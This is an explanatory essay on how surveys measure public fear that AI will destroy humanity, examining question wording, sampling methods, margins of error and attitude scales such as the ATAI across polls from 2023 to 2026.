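# Is public fear that AI will destroy humanity low, and what do low survey answers show?

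## What these surveys measure and what "low" can mean

For some years, pollsters and academic researchers have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity. Some ask whether AI will cause human extinction or end the human race, while others ask whether it could threaten human survival. Here, "extinction question" means any survey question of this kind.

The answers vary even more than the wording. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked Germans whether AI would destroy humanity within ten years, and the average answer fell on the "will not happen" side of the scale's midpoint. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The surveys come from different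 countries and are about two years apart, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in opinion. But the same people could also have answered the two questions differently, because the German survey asked for a prediction and the American poll asked how concerned people were about a possibility.

### Extinction and existential risk

Extinction means no humans are left. Existential risk is wider and covers both extinction and any outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects while people go on living, such as a lasting loss of control over their own future. Survey writers sometimes combine the two in one question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

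Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance, and permanent disempowerment without extinction another 10%, should answer 3% to a question about extinction alone and 13% to a question that covers both outcomes. A phrase like "destroys humanity" is more ambiguous, because one respondent may take it to mean the death of everyone and another the collapse of civilisation.

### Likelihood, worry, agreement and priority

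A survey on extinction can measure at least four things, and reports of the results often run them together.

Judged likelihood is the respondent's estimate of how probable the outcome is. Likelihood questions measure it in words ("not at all likely") or as a percentage. Felt worry is an emotion, and concern questions measure how worried or concerned the person is. An agreement item is a statement, such as "AI will destroy humankind", which people rate from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Priority is how AI ranks among other problems. Ranking questions measure it by having people choose or order threats or political issues, so favoring AI means giving another issue lower priority.

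A hypothetical survey respondent, Ruth, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. This worries her a lot, for the same reason she would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. She does not think extinction *will* happen, since she sees a 95% chance that it won't. At elections she votes on prices, because groceries and rent take most of her pay.

| What a pollster asks Ruth | Her answer | Where the results put her |
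|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction? | 5% | With the doubters |
| How concerned are you that AI could cause human extinction? | Very concerned | With the worried |
| "AI will destroy humankind." Do you agree? | Disagree | With those who reject the idea |
| Which issue matters most to your vote? | Prices | Nowhere near AI |

Ruth's answers are consistent with each other. If everyone in a country answered as she did, one poll would show 100% concern and another would show 0% agreement, and both results would be correct.

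Real samples split in similar ways. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults several questions about AI in one poll. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet half the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%. About 68% worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's negative effects, but that question concerned daily life, so it is weak evidence that people felt calm about extinction. The result is also three years old. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

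The Center for AI Safety's statement is about what the world should do, so a person can agree with it while putting the odds of extinction at 1%, or disagree with it while thinking the danger is real. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that only 23.4% of the people who gave reasons for rejecting the statement dismissed the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many argued that other threats were more imminent.

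Psychologists have reasons to expect a mismatch between how likely people think a threat is and how much they worry about it. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) treat perceiving a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear. They draw on theories in which fear arises when a threat looks serious and the person sees little chance of coping with it. So someone may judge AI dangerous and feel very little fear. Ruth has the opposite combination, strong worry at low odds. This fits earlier work that Meier and Song (2025) review in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*. When people rate a hazard's overall risk, their ratings follow its severity and the feelings it arouses more closely than its perceived probability. Extinction is about as severe as harm can get, so one would expect people to be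 more concerned about it than the odds they give would suggest.

Answers about priority differ most visibly from answers to the other questions. In a poll of 3,008 US registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI among their two top issues. Experts show a similar but milder difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when the experts picked their three top concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, since each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose top concerns from the full list.

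### Four meanings of "low"

Writers who call public fear "low" may mean any of four things.

In the simplest sense, "low" means that a minority says yes, as with the 27% in Jain's poll. How much that shows depends on what everyone else said. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race (the question did not single out AI). That is a minority, but only 45% were unconcerned, and the remaining 14% took neither side.

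"Low" can also mean that the average answer is below the midpoint of the scale, as in the German survey. The average depends on both how many people lean each way and how strongly, so it doesn't show how many expect the worst. It can be low even when a sizeable group does, if the doubters are more numerous or hold their view more strongly.

In a third use, "low" means that AI ranks below other threats. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites YouGov polling from 2023 in which people could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. About 17% picked AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. AI also ranked low, at 6%, in Jain's 2026 poll, but that list was of political issues. A rank shows how AI compares with the other items on a list, not how much people fear it, so AI could come last on a list of things that all frighten people.

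Finally, an answer may be low in the sense that it is below what the evidence warrants. Only this meaning concerns accuracy, and checking it requires an independent estimate of the risk, which opinion polls don't provide. In June 2023, the median American answer was 15%, so most people thought extinction improbable, and fear was low by a simple head count. But Kestin and Soares report that in a survey of AI researchers the same year, the median answer was 5%, even though the question also included permanent disempowerment. If the researchers were right, the public overestimated the risk, but if the true risk is 50%, both groups greatly underestimated it. High answers need the same check, since a poll finding that 73% of Americans are concerned doesn't establish that their concern is justified.

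### Who answers

Pollsters question a few thousand people at most and generalise from them to a country. How well that works depends first on how they find those people.

To draw a probability sample, researchers select at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so they know each entry's chance of selection. The panels that Pew Research Center examined in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* start from the US postal service's list of residential addresses. Researchers mail invitations to a random set of households, then send occasional online surveys to the people who join. The households are chosen at random, but joining is voluntary, and nobody knows the chance that an invited person will accept.

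An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of rewards. The pollster draws a sample from it, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. The National Academies (2024) list Prolific, Qualtrics and Cint among the sources of these samples. The Rethink Priorities poll of June 2023 used Prolific, and Brauner and colleagues also recruited from an online pool.

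Pew also calls opt-in recruitment "convenience sampling", but the clearest example is surveying a group that happens to be at hand. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to a Harvard talk in March 2026 about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was in the 40% to 60% band, and 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI advanced between these surveys, which may explain some of the difference. But the audience was not a representative sample, because people chose to attend a talk about extinction, and Kestin and Soares note this self-selection themselves.

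Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts double, and members of overrepresented groups count for less. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, weighted respondents by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they had passed attention checks. Rethink Priorities instead modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place. It then predicted the answer for each combination of these traits and averaged the predictions, weighting each by that combination's share of the population.

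Both methods assume that, within each group, the people who answered think like the people who did not. Weighting by age cannot help if the under-30s who join survey panels are more at ease with technology than other under-30s. The polling firm Langer Research (2026) cites eight studies to support its statement that such adjustments do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

### The margin of error

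Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error describes how large that luck is likely to be. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual formula is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the population. Multiplying it by 1.96 makes the interval wide enough that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the population share.

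Suppose that 43% of 1,100 people say they are concerned that AI will end the human race. That is a common sample size; YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 US adult citizens about AI in spring 2026. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.2451. Dividing by 1,100 gives about 0.000223, whose square root is 0.0149. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 40% to 46%. Halving the margin would require four times as many people.

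The formula assumes that every respondent counts equally. Weighting makes some people count more than others, and an estimate that depends heavily on a few people is less stable. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey of 1,320 US adults, the formula would give a margin of error of at most 2.7 points. The survey reports a margin of 3.48 points and a design effect of 1.67, which means that its sample carries about as much information as a simple random sample of 790 people.

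The calculation leaves out much larger errors, which come from people who never join a panel, careless answers by some who do, and the questionnaire itself. In an experiment with 1,352 people, Meier and Song found that ratings of a hazard's overall risk moved towards the answers people had just given to more specific questions.

To measure the total error in surveys, Pew asked six samples of about 5,000 US adults each the same questions in the summer of 2021. Three samples came from probability panels and three from opt-in sources. Pew compared the results with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The simple formula gives a margin of error of at most 1.4 percentage points for 5,000 people, but the probability panels missed the benchmarks by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

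Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who usually answer yes whatever the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Such respondents could considerably inflate the share who say yes to a question about extinction. If 20% of honest respondents would say yes, and 8% of the sample says yes to everything, the poll will show about 26% saying yes. Pew could detect the problem because official figures exist for things like voting and government benefits, but nobody can check an extinction poll this way because there is no official figure for how many people fear extinction.

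## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens what was most likely to cause human extinction and let them choose up to three answers. Only 16% chose robots or AI. About ten weeks later, in October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely several predictions about AI were, and 53% said it was very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in ten weeks, and the two questions differed. The August question made people choose at most three threats from a set that also included dangers such as nuclear war, while the October question had them judge AI by itself and call as many predictions likely as they wished.

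Polls that ask about AI alone also ask people to judge different things. Three came out within about two weeks in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents a second, on whether AI models will harm people, and the third, the Quinnipiac University Poll, asked about human survival. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) gives earlier results on a related fear. The wording below for Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac comes from news reports and a press release, so the questionnaires may phrase it a little differently.

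| Poll | Dates and sample | Wording | Answers | No opinion | Usual headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025, 1,128 adult citizens | Which causes are "most likely to cause human extinction" (up to three) | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, pandemic 26%, meteor 22%, robots or AI 16%, others lower | 10% | 16% chose AI |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | "How concerned are you" about "AI dominating humans" | Extremely 21%, very 20%, somewhat 28%, not at all 25% | 5% "unfamiliar with this topic" | 69% concerned |
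| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" "at some point in the future" | Very likely 20%, somewhat 34%, not very 32%, not at all 14% | Not offered | 53% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% | – | 63% at least moderate |
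| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026, US sample | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | – | – | Most are worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% | About 2% | 73% concerned |

The polls by Yahoo/YouGov, Politico and Quinnipiac gave 53%, 63% and 73%. Their wording gets weaker in the same order, from "will destroy" to "could destroy" to "could potentially threaten", and people can accept a weak claim more easily than a strong one. But the polls also get more recent in that order, and Quinnipiac's release mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Opinion on the same subject can change a lot over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the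 share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. A later poll doesn't always give a higher figure, though, since only 27% of Jain's registered voters called extinction from AI likely in mid-2026. We therefore can't tell from the table how many of the 20 points between Yahoo/YouGov and Quinnipiac come from wording. Comparisons within a single poll are more informative, because the same people answered both questions at the same time.

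### "Will", "could" and "threaten"

A person who says that AI will destroy humanity is making a prediction, while one who says that it could is saying only that this is possible, and may put the chance at 1%. "Could potentially threaten" is weaker still, because people can survive a threat.

The answer options can blur these differences. Yahoo/YouGov's statement contained "will", but respondents rated how likely it was, and many seem to have used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both predictions likely. The two are hard to believe together, so this overlap is easier to explain if "likely" meant "possible". Some of these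 respondents may also have ticked the same column all the way down without reading.

Answers to the question just before that list support the same reading. Asked about AI's effect on humanity as a whole, 47% expected it to be mostly negative, but 53% then called it likely that AI would destroy humanity. At least 6% of the sample must therefore have called destruction likely without expecting AI's effect to be mostly negative. That combination would be strange if they were predicting the end of humanity, but less strange if they merely couldn't rule it out.

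News reports often combine "somewhat likely" and "very likely" answers. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) said in its headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. The article itself specified "somewhat or very likely" but didn't report how many people chose each answer. Only 20% had chosen "very likely".

The choice of verb also affects what kind of harm people have in mind. "Destroy humanity" is vague about how much survives, but it describes a completed catastrophe. CBS News asked about AI models harming people, which would include causing a single death. Verasight's "dominating humans" suggests that people would still be alive. A majority could worry about either outcome even if few people expected extinction.

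Quinnipiac's wording doesn't specify who or what would threaten human survival. When the pollster asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of hostile governments or terrorists with powerful software. Others may have been thinking of AI companies. In the same poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of those companies and 29% had "not so much." The 73% were still concerned about human survival, but the figure doesn't measure how many people fear that AI will turn against humans by itself.

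### Deadlines

Yahoo/YouGov asked about "some point in the future", Politico's poll asked about AI eventually destroying humanity, and Quinnipiac's asked about future AI systems. None of these questions set a deadline, which can change the answers a lot. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely the human race was to end within various periods. 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand years.

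Those figures cover extinction from any cause, so the effect of the time frame could be larger or smaller for AI alone. A longer time frame very probably still raises the answers, since anything that happens within ten years also happens within a thousand. This is one reason to expect a low answer from the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, which asked about the next ten years, and a higher one from Yahoo/YouGov.

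A yes is also weaker evidence of fear when the question sets no deadline. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in 600 years can truthfully call it likely "at some point in the future" and not worry about it.

### What people mean by "concerned"

In 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Respondents could reasonably take this to mean either how much the possibility worried them, given how likely they thought it was, or how bad it would be if it happened.

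Suppose Daniel and Priya both think there is a one in a thousand chance that AI will destroy humanity, and both think this would be the worst thing that could ever happen. Daniel takes the question to be about how likely extinction is, so he answers "not very concerned". Priya takes it to include how bad extinction would be, and she answers "very concerned". A pollster would count them on opposite sides, even though they hold the same views.

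This ambiguity probably raises the figures, since almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad. Politeness may raise them further. Saying you are "not at all concerned" about the end of the human race can sound callous, so a respondent who thinks the idea far-fetched may pick a less dismissive answer.

The same YouGov poll gives some idea of how common Priya's reading is. It asked about nine possible causes of extinction. A respondent who was rating only how bad extinction would be should have been equally concerned about all nine, since the outcome is the same. But the share who were at least somewhat concerned ranged from 25% for an alien invasion to 66% for nuclear weapons and for world war, and only 10% were concerned about all nine. So most people were reacting to the particular cause and not just to the thought of everyone dying.

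The ambiguity could be larger than that, however. For AI, YouGov asked the concern question only of people who had not already called the outcome impossible. If it did the same for aliens, many people never had the chance to say how bad an alien invasion would be. People can also mix the two readings and answer based on both how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be.

For an act of God, by contrast, more people saw the threat as likely than were concerned about it. In the poll, 62% said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned, perhaps because some religious people expect such an end without dreading it. For AI, switching from "likely" to "concerned" made almost no difference to the total in that poll, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned. The two groups may not have been the same people, though, and the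 poll dates from April 2023.

"Concerned" is also a mild word. In spring 2026 YouGov asked people to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list. "Cautious" was the most common choice, at 54%, while 47% chose "concerned" and only 23% chose "scared". The question covered AI in general and did not mention extinction, but about twice as many people chose "concerned" as "scared" from the same list. A headline that reports 73% concerned as 73% afraid is therefore likely to exaggerate.

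Large majorities are concerned about AI even when a poll doesn't mention human survival. In March 2026, 80% of 1,397 adults polled by Quinnipiac were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Texas Scorecard, 2026). Six months later, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The polls are too far apart in time for a strict comparison, but concern about human survival was almost as common as concern about AI in general. Some respondents in both polls may have been expressing general unease about AI.

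### Where a yes begins

Politico's result depends on which answers one counts. Only 17% said it was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk gives 37%, and including those who saw a moderate risk gives 63%. The *Express Tribune*'s headline, that a majority "see risk", is based on the widest count. It is accurate, but it does not mean that a majority expect destruction.

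Counting "moderate risk" as a yes makes sense for measuring how many people take the danger seriously, but not for measuring how many think it will probably come about, because a person can call a 5% chance of extinction a moderate or even significant risk. Meier and Song's review suggests that people rate overall risk largely by how severe the outcome would be. A question about the "risk" that AI will destroy humanity may therefore partly measure how horrifying people find that outcome, as a question about concern does.

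The share of respondents who choose the strongest available answer is less sensitive to this problem. It was 20% on Yahoo/YouGov's likelihood question, 17% in Politico's poll almost a year later, and 38% on Quinnipiac's concern question. The two polls about how likely or certain the outcome is nearly agree, and the share on the concern question is about twice as high, although "very likely" and "almost certain" are not equally strong and the dates differ.

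Scales can also have more options on one side than the other. Verasight offered three levels of concern, "extremely", "very" and "somewhat", but only one answer for people who were unconcerned, "not at all". Someone who was only slightly worried could not choose "not very concerned", as they could with YouGov, and might have chosen "somewhat" instead. Counting only "extremely" and "very" would have lowered Verasight's figure from 69% to 41%.

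The number of options also matters for policy questions. In Politico's poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four choices about the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who backed a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred slowing down if they'd had that option. The suggestion that AI is already good enough might also have influenced their answer.

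Support is higher still for measures that don require choosing how fast AI should develop. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, with 9% opposed. Guardrails for AI were very important to 74% and somewhat important to another 17%. These figures are well above the share concerned about human survival, so many people must want safeguards for other reasons.

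### People with no opinion

Yahoo/YouGov did not offer "not sure" as an answer when it asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, so everyone who answered had to choose likely or unlikely. The two questions just before it did offer "not sure". When asked whether AI would be good or bad for their own lives, 17% chose that answer, and 13% chose it when asked the same about humanity.

If 13% had also chosen "not sure" about destruction, drawn proportionally from both sides, "likely" would have fallen from 53% to about 46% and "unlikely" from 47% to about 41%. "Likely" would still have been the more common answer, but the headline could not have said that most Americans expect destruction. If all of the unsure had come from the "likely" side, "likely" would have dropped to 40%. If they had all come from the "unlikely" side, it would have stayed at 53%. Because "not sure" wasn't an option, no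 one can tell which of these results is closest.

There is a case for leaving out the "not sure" option, because it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking, and some who choose it have a leaning they could report if pressed. But predicting the fate of humanity is much harder than naming a preferred candidate. When YouGov asked in 2023 whether humanity would end within the next thousand years, 19% were unsure, and 16% were unsure even about the next ten years.

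The share of people who give no opinion also depends on what kind of question they are answering. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 3% of adults in March didn't know or didn't answer when asked how much AI affected their daily lives. In September, about 2% gave no answer on their concern about human survival, but 13% gave none on whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. It seems easier to report a feeling than to weigh benefits against harms. Nearly everyone can therefore answer a question about concern, including people who have no view on how likely extinction is.

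### What came earlier in the questionnaire

Yahoo/YouGov asked respondents a long series of questions about AI before asking for a prediction about it destroying humanity. It asked whether they saw AI-made content too often (59% said they did) and whether they had ever mistaken it for something real (56% had). It also asked chatbot users whether they were addicted to chatbots and whether chatbots made them dumber, and asked all respondents whether they could fall in love with one.

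This could have made people gloomier about AI, but not all the questions were gloomy. Among chatbot users, 85% had just said they found chatbots helpful. The final list of predictions included AI helping to cure cancer and stop climate change, which 60% called likely. In the published version of the list, the prediction that humans will lose control of AI comes immediately before the one about destruction. If respondents saw them in that order, calling loss of control likely, as 63% did, could have made them more inclined to say the same about destruction. Meier and Song's experiment, in which risk ratings moved towards the answers people had just given, makes such an effect plausible but does not show how large it was here.

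Naming a cause can also raise concern. Early in its April 2023 questionnaire, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. It found that 43% were concerned, compared with 46% when the named cause was AI and 66% when it was nuclear weapons. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. The label fits probabilities better than feelings, because nuclear weapons cannot be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined, but a person may feel little about "the end of the human race" in the abstract and much more when reminded of nuclear weapons.

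If that explanation is right, a question that names AI should produce more concern than one that doesn't. When YouGov asked about "a technology", 41% were concerned. In its September 2026 survey about AI, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned. These results fit the explanation, but the surveys were separate and worry about AI may have risen between them.

### YouGov's check in 2023

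YouGov has once tried to test directly whether the way it asked a question had produced a high result. In early April 2023 it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed to the questions that came before. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another, about a proposed six-month pause in AI development, quoted an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Reading those words might have made people more likely to say they were worried.

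So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction question. It began by asking about human extinction in general, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. Before asking how concerned people were, it asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and let them answer that this was impossible. The 10% who gave that answer skipped the concern question.

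The result was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the larger poll. Another polling firm, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question.

This is good evidence that the warning about "profound risks" did not create most of the concern. If it had, moving it should have lowered the figure sharply. The check also makes it unlikely that people said they were concerned only because the first poll was worded as if AI could end humanity.

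This result is weaker evidence that none of the changes mattered, because YouGov made them all at once and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, removing the warning might have lowered concern by five points while the reminders of nuclear war and other disasters raised it by five. A sample of 1,000 also has a margin of error of about three points, so small effects might not show up.

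YouGov also didn't change the parts of the question that differ most between the 2025 and 2026 polls. In both of its polls, it asked how "concerned" people were about AI causing the end of the human race. The matching results of 46% therefore don't show how people would have answered if the question had used the wording "could potentially threaten human survival".

### Randomised tests of wording

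To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to give different versions of the question to randomly chosen parts of one sample. Because the groups are polled on the same date and their opinions differ only by chance, any gap in their answers larger than chance would explain must come from the wording.

In its second 2023 poll, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the group that read a plain question, 57% supported the pause. A second group read the original version, which included the open letter and its warning, and 61% supported it. A third group also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and could hold back beneficial research, and 60% supported it. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried.

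The test could only have detected a fairly large effect. If each group contained about 333 people, chance alone could produce a gap of seven or eight points between two of them. Still, the results show that comparing separate polls can mislead, even when the wording is identical. The original version received 61% support in the second poll, down from 69% in the first only days earlier. That drop was twice the largest gap between the different wordings. It could have happened because the first poll came soon after the open letter, when the story was fresh, or because the pause question was in a different place in the questionnaire.

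Yahoo/YouGov's October 2025 questionnaire also included a randomised test of wording, on an unrelated subject. Half of the sample said whether they approved of demolishing the East Wing of the White House to make way for a ballroom. The other half answered the same question after reading a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Approval was 26% in both halves. Persuasive wording evidently doesn't always change people's answers, particularly when they already have firm views about the speaker. Fewer people are likely to have firm views on whether AI will destroy humanity, so the result may not apply to that question.

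A similar test of the extinction question would be simple to run. A pollster could take 2,000 people and randomly vary three things: whether the outcome "will" or "could" happen, whether the respondent rates how likely it is or how concerned they are, and whether "not sure" is an option. This would produce eight versions with about 250 people each. To measure the effect of "will" against "could", the pollster would compare all 1,000 people who saw one word with all 1,000 who saw the other, because the remaining differences would be spread evenly across both groups. When opinion is split about equally, the margin of error for the difference between them is

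$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}+\frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to pick up a difference of ten points, the size of the gaps between the Yahoo/YouGov, Politico and Quinnipiac headlines.

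## How rating scales turn answers into a low score

Polls usually report the share of people who chose each answer, while academic studies often ask people to rate statements on a numbered scale and report the average. That average can hide what people think about extinction, because researchers may have combined the extinction question with questions about other things, and because very different sets of answers can produce the same average. Readers who see an average below the scale's midpoint may therefore be wrong to conclude that people aren't afraid of AI.

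### One item among five

Many psychologists measure opinions of AI with the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), which Sindermann, Sha and colleagues introduced in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*. It consists of five agreement items:

- I fear artificial intelligence.
- I trust artificial intelligence.
- Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind.
- Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind.
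- Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses.

In the original version, people rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree), while several later studies use a scale from 1 to 5. Sindermann and colleagues took the statements from a debate in the German media about whether AI would eliminate jobs or harm humankind, and checked which answers went together. They named the group containing trust and benefit "acceptance" and the group containing fear, destruction and job losses "fear". A person's fear score is the average of those last three ratings, so the statement about AI destroying humanity makes up only a third of it.

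An average of three items is most useful when all three measure roughly the same thing. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which is 0 when the items are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, and about equal spread, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

In the German sample, alpha was 0.66 for fear and 0.65 for acceptance, which Sindermann and colleagues considered acceptable for such a short scale. For the three fear items, an alpha of 0.66 implies an average correlation of about 0.39. Squared, that means the answer to one fear item accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the answer to another.

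The job-loss item is the weakest of the three. Its loading, which measures how closely an item follows the factor the three items share, was 0.42 in Germany, 0.29 in the UK and 0.23 in China. The extinction item's loadings were 0.64, 0.70 and 0.69. Multiplying the two items' loadings gives the correlation the statistical model implies between them, which is 0.27 in Germany and 0.16 in China. The Chinese figure is rough because the model fitted the Chinese answers poorly. Knowing whether someone expects AI to cause many job losses therefore barely helps in guessing whether they expect it to destroy humankind. Sindermann and colleagues noted that the model would fit better without the job-loss item, but they kept it and left later researchers to decide whether to use it.

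Ruth, who put the chance of extinction at 5% and worried about it a lot, might fill in the fear items as shown below. Martin, another invented respondent, thinks AI will probably destroy humankind, but is resigned to it and expects few job losses before then.

| | "I fear AI" | "AI will destroy humankind" | "AI will cause many job losses" | Fear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5.3 |
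| Martin | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |

Ruth scores above the midpoint of 5 and Martin below it, although only Martin expects extinction. The scores are reasonable as a description of their feelings, because Ruth is more frightened than Martin, but they would mislead anyone who read them as answers to the extinction question.

### What published fear scores leave open

Studies that use the ATAI usually publish the fear score without the average for each item. Two recent German studies did this with the 1-to-5 version. Montag and Elhai (2025), in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, surveyed 1,048 adults from an online panel and added up the three fear ratings, so scores run from 3 to 15. Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, averaged the ratings of 205 adults surveyed in 2023. The last column below shows every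 result on the original 0-to-10 scale.

| Study | Sample | Fear score | Midpoint | Converted to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sindermann and colleagues | 461 people in Germany, mostly students | 4.64 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Sindermann and colleagues | 413 people in China, mostly students | 4.24 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Sindermann and colleagues | 84 people in the UK, mostly students | 5.15 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Nagel and colleagues | 205 adults in Germany | 2.87 | 3 | 4.7 |
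| Montag and Elhai | 1,048 adults in Germany | 8.20 | 9 | 4.3 |

Four of the five scores are a little below the midpoint. The first three rows show past opinion, since those people answered before ChatGPT was released in 2022. It also isn't safe to compare those three scores with one another. Sindermann and colleagues tested whether people with the same underlying attitude would give the same ratings in all three countries, and the data did not support this.

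None of the five scores shows how people answered the extinction item. In the first German sample, the averages of the three items must add up to about 13.9. If the job-loss item averaged 8 and "I fear AI" averaged 4, the extinction item averaged 1.9, which is a firm rejection. If the job-loss item averaged 3 and "I fear AI" averaged 4.5, the extinction item averaged 6.4, which leans towards agreement.

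The first of these seems closer to the truth. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people on average thought AI would destroy many jobs within ten years but doubted that it would destroy humanity. If people who answer the ATAI think likewise, the job-loss item raises their fear score, and they agree less with "AI will destroy humankind" than we would infer from the score. The usual reading, that few people expect extinction, would then be more accurate than the fear score alone can justify. But this is an inference from a different survey, and publishing the item averages would be a better test.

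Ballestra Caffaratti, Longobardi and colleagues (2025), in *AI adoption among adolescents in education*, gave the ATAI to 933 Italian high school students and treated all five items as a measure of one attitude. A student who expects AI to bring great benefits and then destroy humanity would score near the middle of such a scale, as would a classmate with no opinion.

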